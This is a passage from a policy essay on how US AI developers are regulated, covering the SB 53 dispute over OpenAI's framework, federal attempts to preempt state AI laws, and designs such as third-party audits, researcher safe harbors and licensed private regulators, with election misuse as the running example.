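In an early dispute under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own published framework required. OpenAI disagreed with the group's reading of the framework. No court appears to have ruled on the allegation, so it doesn't establish a violation. But because the framework was public, the group could compare OpenAI's conduct with a written promise that the company could be penalized for breaking.

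### The contest over state laws

Congress could override several of these laws, a step called preemption. In November 2025, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans in Congress were trying again to block states from enforcing AI laws. An executive order later directed the Justice Department to sue states over such laws.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise that would override state laws for three years. The draft covered laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), so it would probably have threatened SB 53 more than the state laws on deepfakes in campaign ads. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's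 complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The midterms made preemption less likely. Rijo (2026) argued in *Democrats win Congress* that the Democrats' victory closed the Republican route to it for at least two years, but President Trump can still veto bills and most of them need 60 votes in the Senate. Rijo therefore expected the state laws to survive and probably multiply. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) saw the veto threat as an opening for light regulation aimed at core concerns.

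The executive branch may keep trying to preempt state AI laws without Congress. EPIC has contested every federal attempt since December 2025 and contends that no president or agency can erase those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. An agency's rule sometimes can, but only if Congress has given the agency that authority.

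Congress can also pressure developers without passing a law. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, predicts that lawmakers will ask developers how they test models, decide which uses to permit and monitor customers. A committee could subpoena enforcement figures that no company has published. But a hearing happens once, and the committee's majority chooses whom to question.

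### Designs between private rules and public regulation

A government can leave developers to write most of their own rules and still correct some of the weaknesses of self-regulation. Robert Gorwa, a political scientist, studied similar arrangements in *The Platform Governance Triangle* (2019), which classified schemes for governing online content by the roles of companies, governments and civil society groups. Gorwa argued that a scheme's success depended on each party's skills, whether people accepted the scheme as legitimate, and who could put pressure on whom. Purely voluntary pledges usually fail on the last point because the companies can ignore the other parties.

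| Design | Failure it would mend | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure of enforcement data | Nobody outside knows how much misuse a developer misses | Somebody has to read private conversations |
| Protected access for researchers | A developer can shut out its critics | Propagandists may pose as researchers |
| Outside audit | Developers assess themselves | Expense, and auditors who depend on their clients |
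| Legal force for a company's promises | A company can break its own rules without penalty | Companies may promise less |
| Licensed private regulators | Governments lack technical skill | Weak competition and capture by industry |

**Disclosing enforcement data** would be useful only if the data included a random sample of conversations. Suppose that a developer's users had 100 million conversations about politics in a month, and reviewers read 20,000 chosen at random. If 10 of these broke the election rules, the monthly total of violations would be about 50,000 (100 million × 10 ÷ 20,000). If the developer had acted on 4 of the 10, it would be catching about 40% of violations, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. To improve the estimate, reviewers would need a larger sample or extra conversations from accounts that looked suspicious, and either would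 expose more private conversations.

A regulator could also require standard tests. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires developers to keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. China uses the test partly for political censorship, and an American government could not impose a similar list of forbidden opinions. But the method would work equally well for testing a developer's own ban on false voting instructions.

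Mandatory disclosure raises a constitutional problem in the United States. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A law that required AI developers to report on election disinformation could face the same challenge.

**Protected access for researchers** matters because the most useful tests of a usage policy often break it. A researcher who asks for a fake photograph of ballot fraud is requesting something the policy forbids, and the developer could close the researcher's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who do such research in good faith. A law could make the promise compulsory, with some vetting to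 keep out impostors. Facebook's decision to cut off the New York University team in 2021 shows why a voluntary promise may not be enough. Protected testing would still only measure what a model will do when asked, not how often real users ask.

Outside audits could combine access to private data with some independence. California took a step towards them in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two laws. SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework for organisations that assess AI systems and requires them to be independent of the companies they assess, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and then bars anyone unregistered from doing the audits it covers, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported. A software trade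 group objected that separate Californian standards would add to the confusion caused by differing rules. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

These audits check the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so they would cover a developer's election policy only if a state law required one.

Supporters compare the auditors to accounting firms, as the Transparency Coalition does in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. But that model has a weakness, because companies usually pay their own accountants. According to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of model time used for testing in one inquiry by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Few non-profits could easily afford that. A government could instead charge every developer a fee and choose the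 auditors itself. This would cost the companies more, but they could no longer dismiss an auditor for criticizing them.

Auditors also lack the settled methods that accountants have. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest, but that building tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remains "notoriously difficult". Even a good auditor may need access to the raw data. In the housing settlement, Meta's reviewer worked from totals that Meta supplied.

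A law could **make a company's own promises binding**, leaving the company free to choose its rules but penalising it for ignoring them. SB 53 does this for catastrophic risks by requiring a large developer to follow its published framework and to publish a justification within 30 days if it makes an important change. An equivalent law for election rules would have made Anthropic explain why it no longer needed its bar on voter targeting, but would still have let it drop the bar.

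A law of this kind could lead companies to promise less. WilmerHale already tells its clients to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments". Because a vague policy is harder to break than a precise one, the law would work best if it listed subjects that every policy had to cover. In the United States, that list might have to stay close to what governments can regulate directly, such as deliberate lies about when and how to vote.

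**Licensing private regulators** would be the biggest change. Clark and Hadfield (2020) set out an early version of the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. Governments would make the political choices by setting targets, such as a low rate of wrong answers about polling places, and would license several private firms to work out how to meet them. Every developer would have to hire one of these firms. The firms would compete on price and efficiency but would lose their licences if they missed the targets.

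Ball's version is voluntary. A developer that passed a private regulator's yearly audit would gain protection from lawsuits over harm customers caused by misusing its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the government revoked a regulator's licence, all of that regulator's clients would lose their protection, which is meant to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient regulator. But the government might hesitate to use a penalty that would hurt careful companies along with careless ones.

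Both versions need enough developers to support several regulators. Hadfield and Clark admit that competition may fail if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. A regulator with three equal clients would lose a third of its income if one left, which would give it a strong reason to be lenient. Clark is also a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would regulate. That is a reason to look closely at who would set the targets, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

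Ball's version would do little for elections. It focuses on physical injury and lost property, and would bar the licensing body from considering other harms unless lawmakers added a matching legal protection. A voter who believes a fake video rarely has grounds to sue the developer, so protection from such lawsuits would be worth almost nothing to developers.

California's SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will test how many developers volunteer for outside scrutiny without protection from lawsuits in return. McNerney's announcement mentions no such protection.
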